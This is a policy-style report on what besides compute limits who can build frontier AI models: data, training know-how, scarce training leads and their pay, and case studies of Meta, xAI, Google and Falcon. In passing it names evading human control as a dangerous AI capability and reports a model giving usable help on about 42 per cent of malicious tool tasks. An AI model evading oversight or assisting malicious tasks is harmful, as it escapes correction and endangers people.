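# Barriers other than compute to building dangerous AI systems

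## What it takes to build a frontier model besides chips

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached at the time. Building one takes data, algorithms (including training methods) and compute (the computing power that specialised chips supply), as well as skilled people to put these technical inputs to work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which lists these inputs, argues that compute is an especially good place for governments to intervene, because chips are physical goods from a very concentrated supply chain, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to withhold.

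Compute is getting cheaper as chips improve and developers find ways to train equally good models with fewer of them. The further this goes, the more who can build a powerful system depends on the other inputs. Some of these, such as published data sets, will do little to stop anyone, but the need for a skill that few people have might hold back even a government.

### The stages of training

Two technical reports describe the work in unusual detail. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) covers a large model the company built from scratch. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six models, and the team published data, code and training logs with it. Neither group had the strongest model of its time, but few developers disclose this much. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), most developers who release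 a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) withhold the training data and the full recipe, or document them only in part.

The work begins with collecting text, and good data that a developer has the right to use is scarce. Models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Microsoft AI gathered 30 trillion of them from web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code. It bought some of this material under commercial agreements and does not name all the sellers. Cleaning the text took a great deal of labour. Off-the-shelf tools for extracting text from web pages often dropped mathematics and code from the surrounding text, so staff wrote separate extractors for valuable sites, then removed duplicates in several passes. The K2 Team used language models to write part of its corpus, about 10 trillion tokens of what is called synthetic text. Microsoft AI chose not to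 use synthetic text at this stage.

Next come small experiments. A full training run costs too much to repeat, so developers try out their choices on small models and extrapolate. Microsoft AI trains a "ladder" of models of increasing size and fits a curve to the results:

L = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss (the model's error in predicting text), C is the compute used in training, and E is the error that no amount of compute removes; A and α come from the fit. If a new design reaches some loss with compute C′, the researchers use the curve to find how much compute the old design would have needed to reach the same loss, and divide that by C′. A result of 1.3 means that the old design would have needed 30 per cent more compute. They repeat the comparison at several sizes, because improvements that look good in a small model often shrink in a large one. Measuring the loss is also difficult,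 because public exam questions leak into training data. The company therefore commissioned worked solutions in mathematics and science from outside vendors and kept them private. This stage needs research judgement and tests that the developer can trust.

Pre-training, the long stage in which the model learns to predict text, then uses most of the compute, and it takes experienced engineers and reliable software to keep it running. The K2 Team had to rewind its largest model's run to an earlier saved copy 40 times, usually after a sudden jump in the loss. Near step 199,555, the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18. An automatic monitor restarted the run from a copy made just before the jump, but the loss kept jumping at nearly the same place until the run went back about 3,500 steps. The run soon failed again further along, and restarted from a single copy more than forty times before a rewind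 to an earlier copy got it through. The team deliberately sets no limit on these restarts, because a cluster of failures is a signal for an engineer to inspect the copy and decide how far back to go. Microsoft AI's run on about 8,000 chips went more smoothly. Its loss recovered from a few early jumps without intervention, and the run took little longer than an uninterrupted one would have. But that run used the fifth major generation of the company's design, and its engineers had made more than twenty improvements to the software and infrastructure along the way.

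Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which the model trains on longer and more carefully chosen documents. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, note that frontier models include this stage but that little has been published on how to build it. The NVIDIA team also found that the usual quick tests at this stage did not reliably predict how well a model would perform after the remaining training, so a newcomer could follow the published outline and still not know whether the training was going well.

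Post-training, which turns the resulting base model into a useful assistant or agent, requires practice tasks and up-to-date know-how. Developers show the model worked examples and apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Suitable tasks are hard to obtain. Microsoft AI started from 102 million proposed code changes on the website GitHub and tried to turn them into programming exercises with automatic tests. It discarded those that lacked a linked problem report, those whose software would not build and those whose tests did not work, which left 265,617, or about one in 380. According to the *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* in the RLHF Book, an online textbook, post-training recipes changed more in the last year than in the three years before it. In 2022 developers ran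 a single sequence of examples and RL; by 2026 many were training separate specialist models and merging them back into one.

Developers need skilled people to test a model's capability and safety throughout its development. Microsoft AI's testers ran more than 2,170 adversarial scenarios, each over several turns of conversation, and fed the failures back into training. The K2 Team gave its largest model 254 malicious tasks to carry out with software tools, and the model supplied usable help on about 42 per cent of them. Neither group's safety work covered structured tests of whether a model could help someone build, for example, a biological weapon. Unlike the other stages, safety testing is not needed to produce a capable model.

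No one person does all the work of building a frontier model. In *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, Raffel suspects that semi-isolated teams of specialists build many of these models. *K2-Horizon* credits 94 people by area of work.

### Why the number of developers matters

A general model may become dangerous because it is good at nearly everything, including breaking into computers, helping to design weapons or evading human control, while a narrow model may be dangerous because of a single skill. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models, but note an exception in biology. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year, and similar tools could help a weapons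 designer. A small group that wants only such a tool needs specialised data and some biologists, but not most of the organisation that a frontier model requires, so barriers to frontier development give little protection against such a group.

For broad capability, the number of developers matters because one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of n developers has a probability p of causing one in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent (an invented figure), the risk is about 5 per cent a year with five developers and about 40 per cent with fifty. The formula assumes that developers' mistakes are independent, which overstates the risk if they learn from one another's near misses. It also assumes that latecomers are as careful as the leaders, which may well understate the risk.

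Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give reasons to doubt that all latecomers will be careful in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Safeguards can make a product worse, so some developers will leave them out, and a larger number of developers will make a wider range of decisions. Some countries will probably keep permissive rules even if others require safeguards. Governments would also have to monitor ever smaller organisations, which the researchers consider both impractical and undesirable.

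Having more developers may also change how each one behaves. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that research groups who see a powerful system at work have strong intellectual and commercial reasons to reproduce it. If they then compete to be first, they put speed ahead of reducing risk, which is a central objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Even developers who worry about catastrophe can end up doing this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls this a collective action problem, because a company that slows down alone falls behind without stopping the others.

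However, Bernardi and colleagues list benefits of open development, including less concentrated markets and power, and more outside scrutiny of models. Having only two developers would mean fewer chances of an accident, but the outcome would depend heavily on those two.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of how capability spreads. Money buys compute at a rate that depends on hardware prices, and compute yields performance at a rate that depends on training methods. If i is the investment, f_h converts it into compute and f_a converts compute into performance, then

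performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money each year (the "access effect"). Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. A fixed budget also buys better performance over time (the "performance effect"). A large company therefore reaches a new capability first, followed by a mid-sized one. Eventually an individual can afford it, but by then the large company has more advanced capabilities.

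How long the leaders can keep their advantage is disputed. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to extra compute diminish so strongly that developers with small budgets will end up close to the best. A later paper by the same researchers, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), argues that the long-run result depends on the mathematical form of the relationship between compute and performance, whatever the subject matter. It adds that if models do converge, regulation may require many actors to comply, or may have to be enforced through the hardware itself. But if a danger begins at a fixed level of capability, the access effect matters whether or not anyone converges, because a follower that reaches that level keeps the capability however far ahead the leader is. The leader's progress can at best supply better defences, which may not be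 enough in biology.

Pilz and colleagues first describe both effects by assuming that everyone learns of the improvements, an assumption they later relax. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. When leading developers keep a method secret, others get it through leaks, by discovering it independently or by hiring someone who knows it. Until they do, f_a is higher for the leader than for the follower, and the follower's costs fall more slowly than the leader's.

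*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on a broad multiple-choice exam to separate the contribution of compute from progress shared by all developers and from advantages specific to one developer. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Some developers of smaller models used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, but at the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance.

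That last figure is the best evidence that chips matter most, but it does not rule out other barriers. The sample includes only finished models, so it leaves out any organisation that had the chips and produced nothing. The compute estimate covers the final model's size and training text, but not the experiments that preceded it. A developer's "secret sauce" also includes good data, engineering skill and the use of stronger models as teachers, as well as secret methods.

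### A condition for reaching a capability level

A developer can reach a given capability level if it meets two requirements:

- it can pay for compute, staff, data and failed attempts, all together;
- it has the necessary know-how, or can obtain it.

Cheaper compute directly reduces only part of the cost of building a frontier model. The table uses invented numbers for a hypothetical group of organisations that all want to build the same model, before and after the cost of compute falls tenfold.

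| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the successful run | $1,000m | $100m |
| Compute for failed attempts | $500m | $50m |
| Staff | $300m | $300m |
| Data and practice tasks | $200m | $200m |
| Total | $2,000m | $650m |
| Organisations that can pay | 20 | 60 |
| Organisations that can pay and have the know-how | 10 | 12 |

In a hypothetical case, the cost of compute falls to a tenth of what it was, and the total cost of building a frontier model falls to about a third. Forty more organisations can now afford to build one, but only two of them have the know-how, so the number of capable developers rises from ten to twelve. Some real companies may well have the money but lack the know-how, since some well-resourced developers have produced weak models.

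The know-how barrier is weaker than it looks in the example. The thirty-eight would offer high salaries to the people they lack, or train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They could also accept more failed attempts. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, a developer should expect 1/q − 1 failures before the first success. The table's cost of failures matches a success rate of two in three. A beginner who succeeds one time in five should expect four failures, which cost $4,000m at the old price and $400m at the new one. Cheap compute therefore lets a developer replace some experience with trial and error, if it has the time and can tell what went wrong.

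### Lag and cost to a newcomer

Two measures show how fast a barrier is eroding. The first is lag, the time between the first developer reaching a capability level and a given follower reaching it. The second is cost to a newcomer, the total an organisation starting without its own team, data or models would have to spend, including on failed attempts, to reach that level at a given date.

The lag between developers and the cost of reaching a given capability level can change independently. Three rich companies might reach a level within months of one another while a newcomer would still need a billion dollars, so the lag among the leaders would be short but few others could follow. Pilz and colleagues point out that society's defences depend on the time between a leading developer's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. The lag sets that time,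 and the cost determines how many such people could build the system themselves.

The lag between a leader and its follower is hard to observe, and so is the cost of building a model. Outsiders see when a company releases a model, which may be months after the company first had it. If a leader holds a model back for six months and its follower releases at once, the release dates make the lag look six months shorter than it was. Published costs are usually incomplete. GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic put the price of the same performance at a tenth of that. Both figures leave out salaries, data and failed training runs.

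## Developers with ample chips and lagging models

If know-how and organisation limit who can build a frontier model, some developers with plenty of chips should have produced weak models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is the clearest case. It fell behind while it owned one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, then spent heavily on staff and mostly caught up.

### Meta's Llama 4

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2024 that the company would have computing power equal to almost 600,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year. In April 2025 Meta released two models in its Llama 4 family, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one called Behemoth. The reception was poor. Meta had advertised that Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, but the version it entered was an experimental one tuned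 for conversation. The version the public could download ranked 32nd. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that staff had massaged the results a little by using different models for different tests.

Behemoth is better evidence about barriers. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed the model's release because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta had enough chips and used them to train a very large model, but it still did not get a product worth releasing. Mertens and colleagues' sample leaves out failures of this kind.

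The failure has several explanations other than a shortage of chips. One is that Meta lost researchers. By Business Insider's count, 11 of the 14 researchers credited on the 2023 paper about the first Llama model had left by May 2025. Timing may also have hurt. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 how much reinforcement learning could improve a model's reasoning, and Llama 4 came out without a reasoning model. A project planned in early 2024 would therefore have looked dated a year later however well Meta ran it. A third explanation is management. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* reported in November 2025 that LeCun had clashed with Meta's leadership over research direction. LeCun lost that argument, which is a reason to treat his criticisms with some caution. The public record does not show how much each of these factors mattered.

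### The hiring drive

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta then recruited from its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in exaggerating the offers, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied receiving one of that size. The New York Times reported a package of about $250 million over four years for a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke. The Wall Street Journal reported that by August Meta had hired more than fifty researchers and engineers and paused recruitment.

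These sums are large for salaries but small compared with the cost of chips. If the fifty had received $100 million each, which is surely an overestimate, the total would have been $5 billion. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, much of it on data centres. A start-up with a billion dollars could hire ten people at that price but would have nothing left for chips.

### Where Meta stands in late 2026

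The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, almost exactly a year after Llama 4 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). Its fourth, Muse Spark 1.3, followed on 2 September. *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the company's own assessment of that model.

Meta's published scores are weak support for that verdict. On DeepSWE, a programming test, Meta reported 75.4 per cent for Muse Spark 1.3. In separate announcements the same week, OpenAI reported 74.1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic reported 67.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. But Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out that these numbers do not come from one controlled experiment. Meta ran its own model and took its competitors' scores from a public leaderboard. The software around a model, such as its tools, time limits and retry rules, can change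 the result a great deal. On another test, Anthropic reported 26.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3 per cent for the same model.

Outside tests give a more reliable picture. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that the model scored 62 and came third, behind two Claude models, at its maximum reasoning setting, which was then available only to Meta's partners. LeMagIT's *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) rated it level with GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5. All three were out by mid-August, so on this measure Meta was at least a few weeks behind.

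In October Meta released a stronger pair, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranked them close to GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. Later that month Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of its index with harder and mostly private tests. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50. Muse Wonder Full had the best score on one of the nine tests but was outside the top five, so its overall score must have been at least eight points below the leader's. The new tests also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. Older tests may make followers look closer than they are, because developers have had time to train for those tests and the leaders have little room left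 to improve on them.

The leading models also kept improving. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index and GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta still offered some of the best performance at a given cost per task.

Outsiders cannot tell how much Meta's new staff contributed to its recovery, because the company changed its people, leadership, software and chips within about a year. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a "ground-up overhaul" that began fourteen months earlier, in which the company rebuilt its software, and says that Meta trained the new models at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. Llama 4 is clearer evidence of a barrier other than compute, because Meta already had the chips and the result was still poor. The recovery mainly shows roughly how long such a barrier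 lasts against a very rich company. Meta took about nine months to produce a respectable model and a little over a year to produce one near the frontier.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven others, most of them researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the University of Toronto. The company released its first model, Grok-1, that November. In 2024 it built a data centre in Memphis, called Colossus, and said it had installed the first 100,000 chips in 122 days. Grok 3 topped LMArena's ranking in February 2025, less than two years after the company's founding and two months before Llama 4 came out.

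xAI is the strongest case for the view that chips and money are nearly enough. It started with no models, no data from an established assistant and no institutional experience, and it had far fewer AI staff than Meta. But xAI's founders had experience from other laboratories, so it did not have to develop its know-how from scratch. It also started late, when much of the basic method was public and investors were keen to fund any plausible team. Another newcomer is unlikely to have Musk's ability to raise money or his willingness to build a data centre so quickly.

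xAI did not keep its place. By February 2026, when Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it, half of the twelve founders had left. In August Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave the merged company's new model 61 points, which put it level with OpenAI's best at the time and just behind Anthropic's. An earlier model, Grok 4.3, had scored 38 on the same index, and Grok 4.5 had scored 56 about a month before. A developer with one of the largest chip clusters in the world had therefore dropped well behind and then recovered quickly. It is tempting to blame the departures for the drop, but the recovery came after them. Grok 4.3 may also have been a smaller or cheaper model than its competitors, in which case part of the gap was a choice.

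The cases of Meta and xAI suggest that the size of a research staff matters less than who is on it and what they decide to build. The next section covers how many people in the world can lead such work.

### Google and Falcon

Google is harder to explain with a simple theory, because it has both chips and research expertise, the two inputs that the other developers lacked at some point. It designs its own AI chips, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Yet *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) found Google clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026. On the paper's benchmark of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4 and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9. The true gap may be wider, because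 safety filters stopped the two leading models from attempting some tasks. On Artificial Analysis's index, though, Carbon was only about two points behind Astra.

Strategy explains Google's position better than chips or talent, neither of which is a convincing explanation. Google has to serve very large numbers of users cheaply and may have focused on models suited to that. Positions also change quickly. Earlier in 2026 the same analysts predicted the demise of Google's Gemini models, and they now admit they were wrong.

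Falcon 180B is an older example in which chips explain part of the result. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, trained it in 2023 on up to 4,096 chips. Training used about four times the compute of Meta's Llama 2 70B, but the model scored only slightly higher on a public ranking by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Even allowing for diminishing returns, the institute gained little from the extra compute. One possible reason is the training data, which was mostly web text and only about 3 per cent code.

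Falcon was also well behind OpenAI's GPT-4, which outside estimates suggest took roughly five times as much compute as Falcon. A shortage of chips is a reasonable explanation for this gap. In late 2023 the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to the Gulf, and the institute moved towards smaller models. It may have moved because it could not get the chips, or because small models suited its users better. Some Chinese developers later got better results than Falcon's with less compute, so a limited supply of chips did not by itself prevent a developer from doing better.

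Developers can also have ample expertise but too little infrastructure. Axios doubted that a group of start-ups with famous founders could compete with companies that owned far more infrastructure, even though the start-ups had leading experts and had raised billions of dollars between them. The group included Safe Superintelligence, led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati.

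### What researchers said in 2022

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers about which inputs held them back. The survey drew on a list of about 31,000 people in the United States who had published AI research or worked on AI in industry, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses between late spring and July 2022. Asked about the project that had contributed most to their field, 90 per cent of respondents rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data.

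The gap between 90 and 52 per cent probably overstates the difference. Respondents rated each input separately, and almost any researcher will say that research takes skill, whereas "large amounts" of compute is a more demanding description. When asked to choose what they would spend money on first if their current project's budget doubled, 52 per cent chose hiring people and about a fifth chose buying compute. Researchers also reported rejecting or abandoning projects more often for lack of people or data than for lack of compute.

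The survey is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers collected the answers months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few of the people they asked had reason to train a very large model. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked at universities. The heaviest users of compute were the most worried about getting enough of it. Gelles and colleagues say that work on large general models is "highly compute-intensive" but involves only a small minority of researchers. That minority includes the frontier developers, so the survey may well be right about most of the field but wrong about frontier developers.

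### Can compute replace researchers?

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can readily make up for less of the other, and complements if each is worth little without the other. A standard formula covers both cases:

Y = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a developer minimising its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ per cent. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

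The table shows the output of a hypothetical laboratory that adds compute but no researchers. Its output starts at 1, and compute and researchers have equal weight.

| σ | Output with ten times the compute | Output with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of inputs, which implies

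ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

where w is a researcher's wage and r is the price of renting compute. Over the period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it for each one. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

The economists then changed one assumption, counting how many experiments at the size of a frontier model the compute could run instead of counting raw compute. Frontier models had grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper, and the number of experiments per researcher hardly changed with the price. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would mean the inputs are almost perfect complements.

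The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If they can, a company can use cheap compute to run thousands of small tests and rely less on its researchers' judgement. If only tests near full size are informative, it can run only a few and needs good researchers to choose them. Microsoft AI tests ideas on a series of increasingly large models, which suggests that the truth is in between, since small tests are useful but some improvements shrink as models grow.

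I would not put much weight on either number, and neither fits the extremes well.

Taken literally, an elasticity of 2.58 means that the laboratory in the table could dismiss all its researchers, buy ten times the compute and produce 3.2 times as much research as before. The data cover only four companies, all successful, and rest partly on rough figures for wages and computing costs. The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, which fits badly with Meta's decision to pay a few of them hundreds of times an ordinary salary. For comparison, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) puts the elasticity between capital and labour in American manufacturing at 0.5 to 0.7.

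Unlike the four companies, a follower is aiming at a capability level that someone has already reached, so the size of the experiments it needs stays roughly fixed. As compute gets cheaper, it can afford more of them each year. If σ is high, it can keep getting closer just by buying more chips. If σ is near zero, cheaper chips help only until the follower has more experiments than its researchers can design and interpret, and after that it has to find better researchers.

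## The people who can lead a large training run

A training lead is responsible for pre-training a large model and getting a usable result. Few people have done this, and companies in the United States and China compete hard for them, so a newcomer with enough chips might still fail for lack of a training lead. How long this shortage remains a barrier depends on how many training leads there are and how quickly other people can learn the job.

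### What the lead decides

The lead makes many of the important decisions before the run starts, including the size of the model, the number of tokens, the mixture of text and the learning rate, which is how far each training step adjusts the weights. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and wastes compute if it is too low. *K2-Horizon* set the learning rate with a rule fitted across several model sizes. It chose the data mixture by predicting how each candidate would score at full size, rather than picking the one that did best in small tests, and this led it to use a lot of web text. For three of the smaller models, it copied the number of layers and the width from Alibaba's published Qwen3 models.

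During the run, the lead has to deal with surprises, such as a sudden jump in the loss. The same institute's earlier report, *K2-V2* (2025), describes letting a narrow spike pass but rewinding the run after a cluster of wide ones. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's PaLM team saw roughly 20 spikes, and each time went back about 100 steps and skipped the text that had set off the jump. Meta's OPT team lowered the learning rate before restarting. The lead often has to choose a response before anyone knows the cause, and a mistake that loses a day on 10,000 chips costs $480,000, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

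The person leading a large training run depends on specialists with different skills. Research leads choose the model's design, decide which experiments to run and judge whether a result will hold at a larger size. Infrastructure engineers split the model across thousands of chips and keep them working. Data leads decide what text to collect, how to clean it and when to change the mixture, as the K2 Team did partway through its largest run. Few people are expert in all of this, but a good overall lead has to know enough to tell whether a problem comes from a bad batch of text or a broken chip.

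In practice the jobs overlap. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI's researchers worked out the shape of GPT-4.5 jointly with the infrastructure teams. No single cluster had enough chips. It quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company had to train across several clusters and could not reuse exactly the software it had built for GPT-4. During the run a rare bug in a standard function for adding numbers produced wrong results without an error message, and engineers spent a long time finding it.

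### Why the experience is hard to get

Large runs go wrong in ways that small ones rarely do. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, cite Meta's figure of one hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 chips. If chips fail at the same rate in a cluster of any size, doubling the number of chips halves the average time between failures.

| Chips in the run | Time between hardware failures |
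|---|---|
| 100 | 19 days |
| 1,000 | 44 hours |
| 16,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 100,000 | 27 minutes |

A university group training on 100 chips can restart its job by hand, since failures occur only once or twice a month. With 16,000 chips, an engineer faces eight or nine failures a day and needs software that handles most of them automatically.

Some faults are also much harder to find. A chip with silent data corruption gives wrong results while appearing to work normally, and because the chips constantly combine their results, one bad number can spread to all of them. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed silent data corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while it trained Gemini. In one case at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines.

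ByteDance's staff also stop training jobs deliberately to alter the code or the data. They did so 9,582 times over three months, which made up about 17 per cent of the incidents the company logged across 778,135 jobs, most of which must have been small. One job on 1,000 chips had 28 separate starts in ten days. New code can contain errors that never appear in small tests, and when a job fails just after an update, it is hard to tell whether the code or the hardware is to blame. People learn to tell the difference mainly by working on such runs.

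Few organisations can offer that practice. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) reported that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 advanced chips. One was High-Flyer, the investment fund that later created the AI developer DeepSeek. The number has surely grown since, but a large cluster gives people this practice only if its owner devotes much of it to a single run for weeks.

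People can also learn to lead large training runs on public supercomputers. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), course material from a United States government laboratory, teaches the practical side of the work, including problems a beginner would be unlikely to foresee. For example, if 50,000 processes all load the same software at once, they can overwhelm the file system before training begins. In *Production Pre-Training at Scale*, Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026) draw on their experience training a model called AuroraGPT on a public supercomputer. They warn that "at scale, failure is the default", and that long training runs conflict with the rules for sharing time on such a machine.

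Better software is reducing the need for this experience. ByteDance has published the design of a system that removes a whole group of suspect machines at once instead of searching for the exact fault, and keeps spare machines ready to take over. On a three-month job with 9,600 chips, it kept training productive for up to 97 per cent of the time. Newcomers can also study the K2 Team's public logs, which show what went wrong in 58 training runs and what the team did about it. Research judgement is harder to pass on through software and logs. In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), Naveen Rao, then head of AI at the software company Databricks, said the supply of infrastructure staff was growing but compared the search for top researchers to "looking for LeBron James".

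### How many training leads there are

The best-known figure for how many people in China can lead large-scale pre-training is only 200. It comes from a headhunter called York, quoted in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr about the scramble for AI staff. A member of ByteDance's personnel department told 36Kr that the company's 2024 list of core researchers to pursue had a few hundred names.

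The worldwide figure has an even weaker basis. It came from The Verge's interviewer, who asked Rao whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model. Rao answered "Yeah". The figure is now two years old, and neither Rao nor York explained how anyone had counted. Both had reasons to stress the shortage, since recruiters earn more when candidates are scarce and Rao was explaining why Databricks paid its staff so much.

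*China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that China had about 52,000 AI researchers in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015. If York is right, about one in 260 of those researchers can lead a large run.

If a developer needs 10 to 20 such people, 200 could staff between 10 and 20 developers, and 1,000 could staff between 50 and 100. The Chinese result fits another recruiter's impression. In *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026), a Tech Planet (Tech星球) article about staff leaving China's large technology companies, a headhunter called Allen says that only about a dozen teams in the country can keep investing in pre-training. Dividing 200 people among twelve teams gives about 17 each, which is within the assumed range. This is mildly reassuring, but recruiters talk to the same people and may be repeating one another.

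The arithmetic assumes that the specialists are interchangeable. If they are not, the scarcest kind sets the limit:

number of developers = the smallest value of N_r / n_r

Here N_r is the number of people in the country who can do role r, and n_r is the number each developer needs. Suppose the 200 consist of 120 research leads, 50 infrastructure leads and 30 data leads, and that a developer needs eight, three and three of them. The research leads could staff 15 developers and the infrastructure leads 16, but there are only enough data leads for 10. (These numbers are invented.)

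York was describing people who can lead the work, and a developer may also need far fewer than ten of them. One or two with capable deputies might be enough. If so, 200 leads could staff 100 developers or more, and the shortage would matter little compared with the price of chips. The number of leads a developer needs is therefore at least as important an uncertainty as the number who exist.

### Pay in China

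Salaries are better evidence that experienced people are scarce, because companies have to back their opinion with money. 36Kr reports the following annual pay, including share options and bonuses.

| Group | Annual package | How many |
|---|---|---|
| The most sought-after | over 100m yuan | a few in each model team |
| Well-known senior staff | over 10m yuan | 10 to 20 in each large company |
| Top new graduates | 5m yuan or more | dozens in each company |
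| Ordinary model researchers | 2m to 3m yuan | the largest group |

Doctoral interns in the most important areas earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. Two years earlier the average was about 10,000 yuan a month.

Tech Planet reports that many core staff at ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, reach 10 million yuan in pay within three to five years of graduating. Allen says that an offer to a core DeepSeek researcher must be around 20 million, which ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) converts to $2.78 million. At these rates, fifteen leads would cost between $21 million and $42 million a year. That is a lot for a start-up but little for a company that can afford a frontier run, so cost alone would not keep out a rich newcomer if the people were willing to come.

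### Movement between companies

Many of these people do change jobs. Tech Planet counts more than a hundred changes in senior AI posts at China's large technology companies and leading model start-ups. It also cites a Jiemian News count of nearly 70 technical staff who left Seed, ByteDance's model-building team, within a year. 36Kr gives the same number for 2025, so the figure may not cover the latest twelve months. Most of the 70 were probably not training leads. Allen says ByteDance's departures look numerous partly because it employs so many AI staff.

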